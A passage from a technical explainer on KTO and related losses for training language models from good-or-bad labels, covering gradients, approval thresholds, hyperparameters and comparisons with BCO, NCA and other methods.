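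The largest change is to loss aversion. In the 1992 value function, $\lambda$ multiplied every outcome below the reference point. KTO assigns weights by label, so answer 3 in the table, a good answer 3 nats below the reference point, gets the weight for good answers even though it counts as a loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues reason that by the end of training all good answers should lie above the reference point and all bad ones below it, so the weights would then correspond to the original $\lambda$. They acknowledge that this does not hold during training, and suggest that a future loss function could give good answers a higher weight while they are below the reference point. Standard KTO has no loss aversion, because the logistic curve is symmetric and both weights default to 1.

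For bad answers, the formula flips the sign inside the logistic function, so the value rises as the answer becomes less probable. Since $\sigma(-u) = 1 - \sigma(u)$, raising the flipped value is the same as lowering the ordinary one.

### Why extreme examples stop counting

Let $z = h(x,y) - z_0$ be an answer's distance from the reference point. The gradient of the loss for one example is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = \mp\,\lambda_y\,\beta\;\sigma(\beta z)\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

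with a minus sign for good answers and a plus sign for bad ones. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more probable. The product $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is the slope of the logistic curve, which peaks at 0.25 at the reference point and shrinks towards zero on both sides.

The corresponding factor in DPO is $\sigma$ applied to the negative of the gap between the two answers' scaled implied rewards. The table compares the two factors at $\beta = 0.1$, for a good answer in KTO and a ranked pair in DPO.

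| Distance from reference point (KTO), or gap between the answers (DPO), in nats | KTO factor | DPO factor |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −20 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| +20 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| +50 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO and KTO both give little weight to an example once the policy has learned it. DPO gives the most weight to examples that the policy gets badly wrong, while KTO gives them almost none. The implied reward is summed over tokens, so a 200-token answer reaches fifty nats if each token becomes only 22% less probable. Long answers therefore reach the flat part of the curve sooner than short ones.

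Ignoring such examples is useful when the label is wrong. Suppose a user accidentally hits thumbs up on a rude reply. As many other examples teach the policy to avoid rudeness, the reply's implied reward falls and the mistaken label loses its influence. But a correct label on an unusual answer can lose its influence in the same way. If the policy needs that answer to learn something difficult, KTO may underfit, meaning that the policy never learns the pattern. The loss treats both cases the same way because each is a good label on an answer that the rest of the data made less probable.

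Neither kind of example loses weight at once, because every implied reward is zero at the start. A mislabelled example begins with full weight and loses it only after other examples have moved the policy in the opposite direction. An answer's low probability under the reference model does not itself reduce its weight, since the implied reward measures change from that model. To reduce underfitting, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. At $\beta = 0.01$, a good answer 50 nats below the reference point keeps 94% of the peak slope, and its gradient is about 3.5 times as large as at $\beta = 0.1$, even though the gradient is multiplied by the smaller $\beta$.

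### The approval threshold

People disagree about answers, so the same answer can receive both labels. Let $q$ be its approval rate, the probability that a rater labels it good. Ethayarajh and colleagues do not state how KTO treats an answer with a given $q$, but the result follows from their loss in a few lines. Write $s = \sigma(\beta[h(x,y) - z_0])$, which rises with the answer's implied reward. A good label then costs $\lambda_D(1-s)$ and a bad label costs $\lambda_U s$, so the expected loss is

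$$q\,\lambda_D(1-s) + (1-q)\,\lambda_U\,s \;=\; q\,\lambda_D + \big[(1-q)\,\lambda_U - q\,\lambda_D\big]\,s$$

Raising the answer's probability lowers this loss only if the bracket is negative, which means

$$q > \frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D + \lambda_U}$$

The right-hand side is the approval threshold. KTO makes an answer more probable if its approval rate is above the threshold and less probable if it is below. The threshold doesn't depend on $\beta$ or the reference point, and with equal weights it is 50%. The effect of loss aversion in KTO is to raise this threshold. If a developer copied Tversky and Kahneman's coefficient by setting $\lambda_U = 2.25$ and $\lambda_D = 1$, more than 69% of raters would have to approve of an answer for KTO to make it more probable.

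The expected loss is a straight line in $s$, so its minimum is at one end of the range. An answer with 51% approval and one with 99% approval both have the lowest expected loss when $s$ is as high as possible. With equal weights, the expected gradient for the second is 49 times that for the first at the same point on the curve. Approval rates therefore affect the speed of training, but the loss does not train the policy to match them.

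One of Ethayarajh and colleagues' proofs contains the same bracketed expression. They consider a prompt with only two possible answers, where a majority $p$ of raters prefers the first and the rest prefer the second. They convert each preference into one good label and one bad label, so the majority's answer has an approval rate of $p$ and the other has $1-p$. With equal weights, every KTO update shifts probability from the minority's answer to the majority's.

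On the same data, DPO's best policy instead multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the majority's answer by $(p/(1-p))^{1/\beta}$. With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 58. If the reference model made the minority's answer 100 times as probable as the majority's, DPO's best policy would still favor the minority's answer. Ethayarajh and colleagues count KTO's siding with the majority as an advantage when raters contradict one another, but they also warn that always doing so conflicts with many theories of fairness.

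#### What balancing the labels does

Product logs rarely contain equal numbers of good and bad labels, and developers often correct for this with the weights. Let $n_D$ and $n_U$ be the numbers of good and bad examples. If the weights make the two groups count equally, so that $\lambda_D n_D = \lambda_U n_U$, the threshold becomes

$$\frac{\lambda_U}{\lambda_D+\lambda_U} = \frac{n_D}{n_D+n_U}$$

which is the overall share of good labels. An answer then has to beat the average approval rate of the dataset. In a log where 90% of labels are thumbs up, balanced weights make KTO lower an answer that 85% of users like. Equal weights would make it raise nearly everything.

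Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend going slightly beyond balance, with a ratio $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ between 1 and 1.5. This lowers the threshold a little:

| Share of good labels | Threshold, equal weights | Threshold, ratio 1 | Threshold, ratio 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 86% |

The derivation treats the reference point as fixed. This is accurate within a single update, because the trainer does not backpropagate through it. The reference point moves between updates, which changes the size of each example's later gradient but not its direction.

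The more serious simplification is that the derivation considers each answer separately. The probabilities of all answers to a prompt add up to one, so an answer above the threshold can still lose probability if KTO pushes other answers up more strongly. The answers also share the network's parameters, and in a real log almost every answer is unique and has a single label, so $q$ is in effect the approval rate among answers that the network treats alike.

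A single threshold for all prompts works poorly when some kinds of question are harder than others. For example, the deployed model that writes well and codes badly might have logs with equal numbers of writing answers with 90% approval and coding answers with 40%. The balanced threshold would then be 65%. KTO would raise the probability of a typical writing answer and lower the probability of a coding answer with 60% approval, even though that code is well above the model's usual standard. Raters' strictness also matters, because more lenient raters, human or simulated, put more answers above any fixed threshold.

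### Choosing the settings

Ethayarajh and colleagues find that results depend more on the learning rate than on any other setting. For models of about 8 billion parameters, they give $5 \times 10^{-7}$ as the default for DPO and $5 \times 10^{-6}$ as the best for KTO, whether or not supervised fine-tuning came first. They explain that KTO uses larger steps because its implied rewards, measured from the reference point, tend to stay much smaller than DPO's. KTO's factor in the gradient table is also half of DPO's at the start of training, which would favour larger steps, but common optimisers such as AdamW largely cancel such constant factors by rescaling the gradient.

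A learning rate that is too high can be recognised because the implied rewards of good and bad answers both fall. Ideally, only the rewards of bad answers fall, while those of good answers rise, or stay flat if the reference model is already hard to improve on. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for KTO in the company's open-source training library TRL, suggests watching the gap between the two rewards instead. A growing gap is not enough by itself, because it can also grow while the model becomes less likely to produce good answers.

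The same documentation is more cautious about the learning rate, advising most users not to exceed the library's default of $10^{-6}$ at $\beta = 0.1$. It strongly recommends staying between $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and running more passes through the data if the dataset is small. An example in an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* used $5 \times 10^{-7}$. But the sample command in *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, a co-author's copy of the code released with KTO, uses $5 \times 10^{-6}$ at $\beta = 0.1$, five times Hugging Face's limit for most users. Published trials support the higher figure, but they cover only Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models trained on UltraFeedback. Hugging Face gives no measurements to support its limit. A developer with a different model or dataset would do well to try several values across the recommended range.

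The usual choice for $\beta$ is 0.1. The table shows, for some of the recommended values, how far an answer must be from the reference point before its slope factor drops to half the peak.

| $\beta$ | Distance at which the factor halves | When Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 176 nats | Bottom of the range for a model already fine-tuned on the same data |
| 0.1 | 18 nats | Most cases |
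| 0.5 | 3.5 nats | Top of the range for a reference model that is already very capable |

A large $\beta$ makes the training updates shrink sooner, which limits how far the model drifts from the reference model. This matters more when the reference model is capable, because drifting can lose more of its ability. In the KTO paper's trials on UltraFeedback, the recommended $\beta$ for Llama-3 8B was 0.10 without prior fine-tuning, 0.05 with it, and 0.25 for the Instruct version, which its developer had already aligned. The paper adds that the best $\beta$ for DPO isn't necessarily the best for KTO.

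Batch size matters more for KTO than for most losses because the reference point comes from the batch, and a mismatched pair requires at least two examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues used 32 examples per update and recommend between 8 and 128. Trainers often process several small batches before each update, so the number of examples per update is the total across those batches. The reference point, however, depends on the size of each batch, so a large total does not make up for tiny batches. Hugging Face gives separate recommendations for the two quantities, with at least 4 examples per batch and between 16 and 128 per update.

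The rule for the weights came from experiments. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, it gives $\lambda_U = 1$ and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 15. On imbalanced samples from three human-preference datasets, a 4:3 ratio of total weight on good answers to total weight on bad ones worked best, whichever label was rarer. On UltraFeedback, 1:1 worked best. Hugging Face recommends a ratio between 1:1 and 4:3. Ratios above 1 favour good answers, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones, and that a ratio below 1 may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output. With equal numbers of good and bad labels, a ratio of one half would raise the approval threshold to 67%.

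Some datasets contain scores instead of labels. The simplest way to convert them is to label everything above a cut-off good and everything below it bad, and to give extreme scores more weight. Hugging Face mentions that some users have trained successfully on only good or only bad answers, but warns that the learning rate should be low if all the answers are bad. With only good labels, KTO has no answers to make less likely. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a model this way at $\beta = 0.01$, it averaged 29.6 over six benchmarks, practically the same as the 29.7 from supervised fine-tuning on the same answers.

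### Leaving out the reference point

The mismatched pairs require an extra pass through each network, but the trainer can sometimes skip them. If the developer has already fine-tuned the model on the same good answers and uses the result as the reference model, the policy has little left to learn from those answers. Training then mostly moves probability away from bad answers and spreads it widely, which keeps the KL divergence small, and the estimate soon approaches zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that setting $z_0 = 0$ is acceptable in this case. They consider the estimate necessary if the model was not fine-tuned first or was fine-tuned on other data.

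TRL's `apo_zero_unpaired` option amounts to KTO with the reference point at zero. In a user's 2025 copy of Hugging Face's *kto trainer* code, its loss is $1 - \sigma(\beta h)$ for a good answer and $\sigma(\beta h)$ for a bad one. The option comes from a separate paper, and Hugging Face recommends it when the good answers are better than what the model would normally write.

With the standard option, the code follows the published method closely. It shifts the answers by one place, computes the average without gradients, pools it across all processors and clamps it at zero. The current documentation adds a restriction that the KTO paper does not mention. TRL must read the data in a fixed order, because it prepares the mismatched pairs in advance from neighbouring examples and random shuffling during training would break them. Developers should therefore check the order of their data beforehand.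 If neighbouring examples share a prompt, as they might after someone splits ranked pairs into separate labels, the "mismatched" answers would match the prompt, and the reference point would include the extreme implied rewards that the shift is meant to avoid.

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* announcement did not list KTO among the library's stable trainers. Stable status depends on how heavily people use a method and how much work it takes to maintain. By version 1.11.0, from August 2026, Hugging Face's *TRL* page listed KTO among the main trainers, alongside the DPO trainer.

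## Learning from good-or-bad labels as a classification problem

Sorting answers into good and bad is a classification task, and classifiers have a standard loss that does not rely on prospect theory. Several groups have started from that loss, or from other parts of statistics, and developed training methods that closely resemble KTO. The most similar is Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), which Jung and colleagues derived from DPO.

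### A bound on the DPO loss

A binary classifier computes a score for each example, called a logit, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. In BCO the logit is $\beta h(x,y)$, the scaled implied reward that DPO also uses, so training the classifier trains the policy. The standard loss, binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. This loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ for a good answer and $-\log\sigma(-\beta h)$ for a bad one.

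To connect this with DPO, take a ranked pair, label the preferred answer good and the other bad, and write $a$ and $b$ for their scaled implied rewards. Since $-\log\sigma(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$, the two costs add up to

$$\log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})\big] = \log\big[1 + e^{-(a-b)} + e^{-a} + e^{b}\big]$$

The DPO loss for the same pair is $\log[1+e^{-(a-b)}]$. The cross-entropy differs only by an extra error term, $e^{-a} + e^{b}$, inside the logarithm. This term is always positive, so the cross-entropy is always above the DPO loss. If training brings the cross-entropy close to zero, the DPO loss is also close to zero.

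The bound is useful because each loss term on the left involves only one answer. A trainer can average the losses for good answers and for bad answers separately, without knowing which answers were paired, whereas DPO's loss can't be split this way.

The bound is loose at first. Before training, both implied rewards are 0, the error term is 2, the cross-entropy is 1.39, and the DPO loss is 0.69. In the earlier example of two summaries, with scaled rewards of +0.2 and −0.3, the cross-entropy is 1.15 and the DPO loss is 0.47. The error term shrinks as good answers gain probability and bad ones lose it.

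### The reward shift

Both answers often lose probability during training. Suppose the scaled rewards have fallen to −2 for the good answer and −6 for the bad one. The DPO loss is only 0.02, because it depends on the gap of 4 between the rewards, but the cross-entropy is 2.13, because the classifier still classifies the good answer as bad.

Jung and colleagues therefore subtract a number $\delta$ from every scaled reward. This leaves the gap unchanged, so the bound still holds, but the error term becomes $e^{-(a-\delta)} + e^{b-\delta}$. The product of these two terms is $e^{-(a-b)}$ for any $\delta$, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The two terms are equal at the midpoint, $\delta = (a+b)/2$. In the example, $\delta = -4$ reduces the cross-entropy from 2.13 to 0.25.

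With binary labels, there are no pairs to take midpoints from, so BCO uses one $\delta$ for all examples. It sets $\delta$ halfway between the average scaled reward of good answers and that of bad answers, and smooths it with a moving average. The loss measures each answer against $\delta$, as KTO's loss does with its reference point, but $\delta$ is computed from the labelled answers themselves and can be negative.

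Tightening the bound also weakens the push to raise a good answer's reward after it has fallen, which the derivation doesn't show. Without the shift, the loss pushes hard to raise the good answer's reward from −2. With $\delta = -4$, that push is about seven times weaker, because the reward is already well above the new level. The shifted loss therefore does less to stop the rewards of good and bad answers from falling together, which was the weakness of DPO illustrated earlier. KTO's reference point, by contrast, cannot fall below zero, even when the rewards do.

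### Where the log loss settles

KTO and BCO treat disagreement between raters differently. Consider an answer with approval rate $q$, and hold $\delta$ fixed. With every label counting equally, its expected cross-entropy is

$$-q\log\sigma(\beta h-\delta) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(\beta h-\delta)\big)$$

This is smallest when the predicted probability equals the approval rate, $\sigma(\beta h - \delta) = q$, or

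$$\beta h = \delta + \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The last term is the log-odds of approval. KTO has no such stable point and keeps moving the answer's probability in one direction, which depends on the approval threshold.

| Approval rate | Log-odds | Resting place of the log loss at $\beta = 0.1$, relative to $\delta$ | KTO with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 4 nats below | keeps pushing down |
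| 51% | 0.04 | 0.4 nats above | keeps pushing up |
| 60% | 0.41 | 4 nats above | keeps pushing up |
| 99% | 4.60 | 46 nats above | keeps pushing up |

When raters disagree about an answer, it therefore stays near $\delta$ under the log loss, and raters in the minority keep some influence over the policy. In practice the contrast is weaker, because most answers have only one label, and no finite value minimizes the log loss for a single label either. The difference appears only where the network averages over the labels of similar answers.

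The same formula shows that minimizing a bound on DPO's loss need not produce DPO's policy. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, DPO's best policy has a scaled reward gap of 0.41 between them. When the pairs are split into good-or-bad labels, A is labeled good 60% of the time and B 40%, so the gap under BCO's best policy is 0.81. On such data, BCO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives the same policy as DPO with $\beta = 0.05$. Both methods rank A above B, but at the same $\beta$, BCO moves the policy twice as far from the reference model.

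The two losses also handle apparent mistakes differently. For a good answer, the gradient of BCO's log loss has the factor $1-\sigma(u)$, where $u = \beta h - \delta$. KTO's factor is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, and the extra $\sigma(u)$ is nearly zero for a good answer that the policy has made very improbable. BCO therefore keeps learning from examples that KTO ignores, including mislabelled ones.

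### Matching the prompts

Averaging good and bad answers separately is valid only if the two groups have the same mix of prompts. The log of the deployed model that writes well and codes badly breaks this condition, because its good answers come disproportionately from writing prompts. A classifier could do fairly well on that log by recognising only the kind of prompt.

BCO corrects for this by giving each bad example a weight equal to the density ratio $p^+(x)/p^-(x)$, which is how common the prompt is among good examples divided by how common it is among bad ones. The full loss is

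$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[-\log\sigma(\beta h-\delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\Big[-\frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)}\log\sigma(\delta-\beta h)\Big]$$

Jung and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a second, much smaller classifier that takes only the prompt as input and predicts which label its answer received. The predicted probability of good divided by that of bad gives the ratio if the two labels are equally common, and is otherwise off by a constant factor. Their classifier feeds the output of a frozen 137-million-parameter text-embedding model to eight logistic regressions.

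The log from the previous section, half writing with 90% approval and half coding with 40%, shows the effect. Writing prompts make up 69% of the good examples and 14% of the bad ones, so a thumbs-down on writing gets a weight of 4.8. Coding prompts make up 31% and 86%, and a thumbs-down there gets 0.36. Within each kind of prompt, bad examples now have the same total weight as good ones, and the resting place becomes

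$$\beta h = \delta + \log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{m(x)}{1-m(x)}$$

where $m(x)$ is the average approval rate for that kind of prompt. A coding answer with 60% approval lands 0.81 above $\delta$, while a writing answer with 85% approval lands 0.46 below. Balanced KTO, with its single threshold of 65%, would treat them the other way round. The correction removes a rater's general strictness only if the prompt reveals who the rater is.

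Matching also relies on the answers to a given kind of prompt being comparable in the good and bad halves of the data, and it affects how much weight each kind of prompt gets in training. Reweighting the bad examples to match the good ones concentrates training on the kinds of prompts where users already liked the answers. In this example that means writing, although the model needs to improve at coding. One can instead reweight the good examples to match the bad. Jung and colleagues tried this and got their best result on one dataset, but on another it did worse than no matching.

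### How BCO performed

Jung and colleagues trained two models, StableLM-2 (1.6 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion), and had GPT-4 judge the results. Their first experiments used ranked pairs from UltraFeedback and from Anthropic-HH, a collection of human preferences. Each prompt had both a good and a bad answer, so the experiments needed no matching and could test the shift alone.

On Anthropic-HH, KTO improved the win rate over the fine-tuned starting model by about half as much as DPO did. Plain cross-entropy also did worse than DPO. Adding the shift to cross-entropy raised its win rate considerably on both datasets, and the shifted version beat DPO in two of the four combinations of model and dataset.

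KTO's weak showing may partly reflect the settings. All the methods used $\beta = 0.1$ and the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, although KTO usually needs a higher one than DPO. (The BCO paper also misstates KTO's value function, choosing between its two cases by the sign of the reward instead of the label. The experiments used Hugging Face's code, so the slip should not have affected them.)

Jung and colleagues tested the matching in a second experiment. They took good answers mainly from one group of UltraFeedback prompts and bad answers mainly from another, and varied the share of prompts that had both. When that share was 25%, both KTO and a version of BCO without matching did worse than the starting model on the group that had supplied most of the bad answers, while full BCO still did better than the starting model.

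The third experiment imitated a product log. The researchers used UltraFeedback answers from one chat model at a time, labeling answers with a helpfulness score of 5 as thumbs up and the rest as thumbs down. This left some kinds of task with far fewer thumbs up than others. BCO with matching beat BCO without it for both base models on all three chat models' answers, while KTO failed to improve StableLM on two of the three sets of answers. The labels imitate user feedback only loosely, since UltraFeedback's scores come from an AI rater.

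For StableLM, Jung and colleagues also measured each part's contribution, as the win rate against the answers of GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Training loss | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.2% |
| With reward shift | 13.8% |
| With matching | 14.8% |
| With both (BCO) | 16.2% |

BCO's win rate fell to 14.6% when one logistic regression replaced the eight, barely above the win rate with the shift alone. The gain from matching evidently depends on how well the small classifier estimates the ratio.

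An experiment by Ethayarajh and colleagues instead favored KTO's original loss. They replaced the logistic value in KTO with its logarithm, which turns the loss into cross-entropy but keeps KTO's reference point. After one pass through UltraFeedback, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 42.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 53.5 for standard KTO. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 43.2 against 52.6, but on two other benchmarks the difference was only 0.3 points. The results suggest that the shape of the loss can matter as much as the level from which the loss measures rewards. They don't show that KTO beats BCO, because the variant had neither BCO's shift nor its matching.

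### From labels to scores

Some datasets give every answer a score, and reducing the scores to labels loses information. In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) keep the scores by changing what the classifier predicts. Their method, NCA, treats each answer as coming from either the reference model or the optimal policy of the KL-penalised objective, and trains the policy to predict which one.

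NCA needs $K$ scored answers to each prompt. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one, turns them into weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[w_i\log\sigma(\beta h_i) + \frac{1}{K}\log\sigma(-\beta h_i)\Big], \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights favour the best answers. Every answer appears as a good example with weight $w_i$ and as a bad one with weight $1/K$. The two pressures balance when $\beta h_i = \log(K w_i)$. For four answers with invented scores and $\tau = 1$:

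| Score | Weight as a good example | Weight as a bad example | Scaled reward at balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | +0.97 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.03 |
| 7 | 0.09 | 0.25 | −1.03 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.25 | −4.03 |

The gaps between these rewards match the gaps between the scores, as they should under the optimal policy. The loss also fixes the rewards' absolute level. The best answer's weight is at least $1/K$, so its target is never negative, and the loss resists the decline in good answers' probability that DPO allows. Chen and colleagues also derive a version that compares the answers only with one another. With two answers and a temperature approaching zero, that version becomes DPO, and it also tends to let good answers lose probability.

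They tested both versions on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, using UltraFeedback scores for four answers per prompt. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of 10, NCA scored 7.52 and the comparative version 7.63, compared with 7.34 for DPO and 7.12 for KTO. In direct comparisons, NCA's answers beat DPO's 59.4% of the time. Much of that advantage may come from training on more answers, because a DPO model trained on three pairs per prompt beat one trained on a single pair 58.1% of the time. On AlpacaEval, which GPT-4 also judges, KTO scored 91.9%, slightly ahead of NCA's 90.3%.

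Regression is another way to use a score. Recall from the derivation of DPO that, at the optimum, an answer's reward equals $\beta h(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If $V(x)$ estimates that term, a trainer can penalise the squared error

$$\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta h(x,y)\big)^2$$

for each answer separately. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, base Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) on a mean-squared objective for data with one answer and one piece of feedback per prompt. They report better results than KTO with T5, a family of language models older and smaller than most of those discussed here.

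Squared error is minimized at the average label. With labels of 1 for good and 0 for bad, this gives $\beta h = q - V(x)$, which rises linearly with the approval rate. At $\beta = 0.1$, answers with 51% and 99% approval end up about 5 nats apart, whereas the log loss puts them about 46 nats apart. The term $V(x)$ also adjusts for prompts that usually get good or bad ratings, which BCO does through its weights. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that DRO treats a whole answer as one action, so it cannot make efficient use of feedback on individual steps in mathematics and other multi-step work.

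Neither method can learn much from one isolated answer. With $K = 1$, both of NCA's weights are 1 and the loss is lowest when the implied reward is zero, so the policy stays where it started. In the regression, if $V(x)$ is free to take any value for each prompt, it could simply equal the score, leaving the policy nothing to learn. $V(x)$ has to generalise across similar prompts for the policy to learn anything.

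Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, study the easier case in which every prompt comes with several labelled answers. They ask when a learner can use such data to pick a good answer from a new set of candidates, without changing the policy. The answer depends on how flexible the possible standards of goodness are. Take a list of prompts with two answers each, and suppose that for every way of calling one answer in each pair good and the other bad, some possible standard agrees. Then the labels on one pair give no information about the other pairs. Learning is possible exactly when there is a limit to how long such a list can be. The procedure in their proof uses the binary labels to learn how to compare two answers, then runs a tournament among the candidates. They leave open the case of one answer per prompt.

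### Measuring the distance between good and bad answers

A classifier can separate two sets of answers only as well as the sets differ, so its best achievable loss measures how far apart they are. Haldar and co-workers developed this view of preference training in 2025, and Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, extend it to rankings. The general loss is

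$$\mathcal{L}_f = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[g(\beta h)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[f^*(g(\beta h))\big]$$

The function $f$ defines a divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions. The function $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$, and $g$ is an increasing function that keeps the rewards in the range where $f^*$ is defined. At the optimum, the negative of the loss equals the divergence between the distributions of good and bad answers.

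Different divergences give different training methods. KTO corresponds to total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of answers. BCO corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. KLDO, a method from the 2025 work, corresponds to the KL divergence. These matches apply to the basic shape of each loss and leave out KTO's moving reference point and BCO's weights.

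The choice of divergence determines how the optimal policy uses an answer's density ratio. This ratio is the answer's probability among good answers divided by its probability among bad ones. Suppose clear explanations make up 60% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. Their density ratio is 6, and BCO gives them a scaled reward of $\log 6 = 1.8$ relative to $\delta$. Total variation depends only on whether the ratio is above or below 1, which is why KTO keeps pushing in one direction. KTO's loss can therefore also be derived from statistics alone, which matters for whether psychology explains its success.

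For rankings, Haldar and colleagues treat each answer as a good example relative to those below it and a bad example relative to those above. They collected five answers per UltraFeedback prompt, had a reward model rank them and kept only the rankings with clear differences in score. On Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the versions based on total variation and on the reverse KL divergence beat two established methods for rankings. The total variation version has the same shape as KTO, so this agrees with Ethayarajh and colleagues' result for the logarithm. But the filter removed most of the close comparisons, where pushing every answer to one side should do the most harm.

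### When some of the labels are missing

BCO needs both good and bad labels because $\delta$ lies between the average rewards of good and bad answers. Some collections have only one kind of label, and many have none.

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few ranked pairs and many unlabelled answers. Its method, SSPO, scores each answer by its average log-probability per token, with no reference model. It then estimates how the scores of preferred and rejected answers are distributed and finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest of them. Unlabelled answers above the threshold are provisionally labelled good, and the rest are labelled bad. Training relies entirely on the real pairs at first and gradually shifts weight to the provisional labels.

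A theorem guarantees, under certain assumptions, that some threshold separates all the preferred answers from all the rejected ones with high probability. The assumptions are demanding, since a 95% guarantee with 611 pairs requires the average scores of the two groups to be about nine standard deviations apart. If the averages were two standard deviations apart and the scores in each group followed a bell curve, the best threshold would mislabel about 16% of answers. Lee and colleagues present the theorem as a conceptual foundation, and their plots show that the two groups' scores overlap heavily early in training.

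SSPO still did better than KTO. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SSPO reached a win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, using 611 pairs from UltraFeedback and about 20,800 unlabelled answers from UltraChat, a collection of AI-written conversations. KTO reached 16.4% with the same pairs and 18.8% with ten times as many. On Llama-3 8B with 611 pairs, however, SSPO led KTO by less than half a point.

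The provisional labels may not explain all of SSPO's advantage over KTO and DPO, because those methods did not get the extra answers. UltraChat's answers are mostly good, and a model could improve by imitating them. In a small synthetic test, Lee and colleagues swapped the labels on half the pairs, which should make the pairs uninformative on average. With ten pairs, SSPO still chose correctly 76% of the time, so some of its accuracy must have come from something other than the pairs.

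*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers a case with only good examples. To make a model write like a particular user, it treats that user's past texts as good answers. Labelling other people's texts as bad answers, the obvious choice, teaches the model to avoid ordinary good writing along with other people's habits, because most of those texts are competent.

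Their correction comes from positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of statistics for data in which some examples are known to be positive and the rest could be either. If a fraction $\rho$ of the other users' texts would also suit the target user, the average loss from calling them all bad is a mixture:

$$L_{\text{others}} = \rho\,L_{\text{target}} + (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{truly bad}}$$

A trainer can compute $L_{\text{target}}$, the average loss from calling the target user's own texts bad, then subtract $\rho L_{\text{target}}$ and divide by $1-\rho$ to get the loss on the truly bad texts without identifying them. The method, C-BPO, sets the result to zero if it is negative. It estimates $\rho$ beforehand with a classifier for distinguishing the target user's texts from other people's.

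Ma and colleagues tested this on five writing tasks with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The scores are ROUGE-1 scores, which measure word overlap with what the user actually wrote.

| Training | Abstracts | Reviews | Forum posts | Headlines | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General fine-tuning (starting model) | 0.357 | 0.289 | 0.253 | 0.200 | 0.514 |
| Fine-tuning on the user's texts | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
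| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than fine-tuning on the user's texts in all five tasks, and on headlines and titles they made the model worse than it was before training. Both losses treat every "bad" label as correct, and here many of those labels were wrong.

C-BPO also changes the reference point, because other people's texts usually far outnumber one user's. Ma and colleagues argue that BCO's $\delta$ drifts towards the more common label when a trainer computes it from each batch. A pooled average does drift this way. With good answers at +1, bad ones at −1 and ten bad answers for every good one, it is −0.82. But BCO's published formula takes the midpoint of the two groups' averages, which would stay at 0. That midpoint can still be noisy, since a batch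 may contain very few good examples. C-BPO keeps a separate moving average for each group across batches and uses their midpoint. When Ma and colleagues used 1.5 texts by other people for each of the user's own, C-BPO without the separate averages did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for users with a short history. For users with a long history, C-BPO performed well with or without them.

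## Good-or-bad labels against ranked pairs in experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on the same data. This surprised them, because they had designed KTO on the assumption that a larger supply of labels would make up for a weaker signal. Splitting a ranked pair into a good label and a bad one discards the record of which answers a person compared, so DPO would be expected to do better whenever pairs are available. Later comparisons by other groups tend to favour losses that compare two answers, although KTO often still does better in mathematics.

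### The 2024 comparisons

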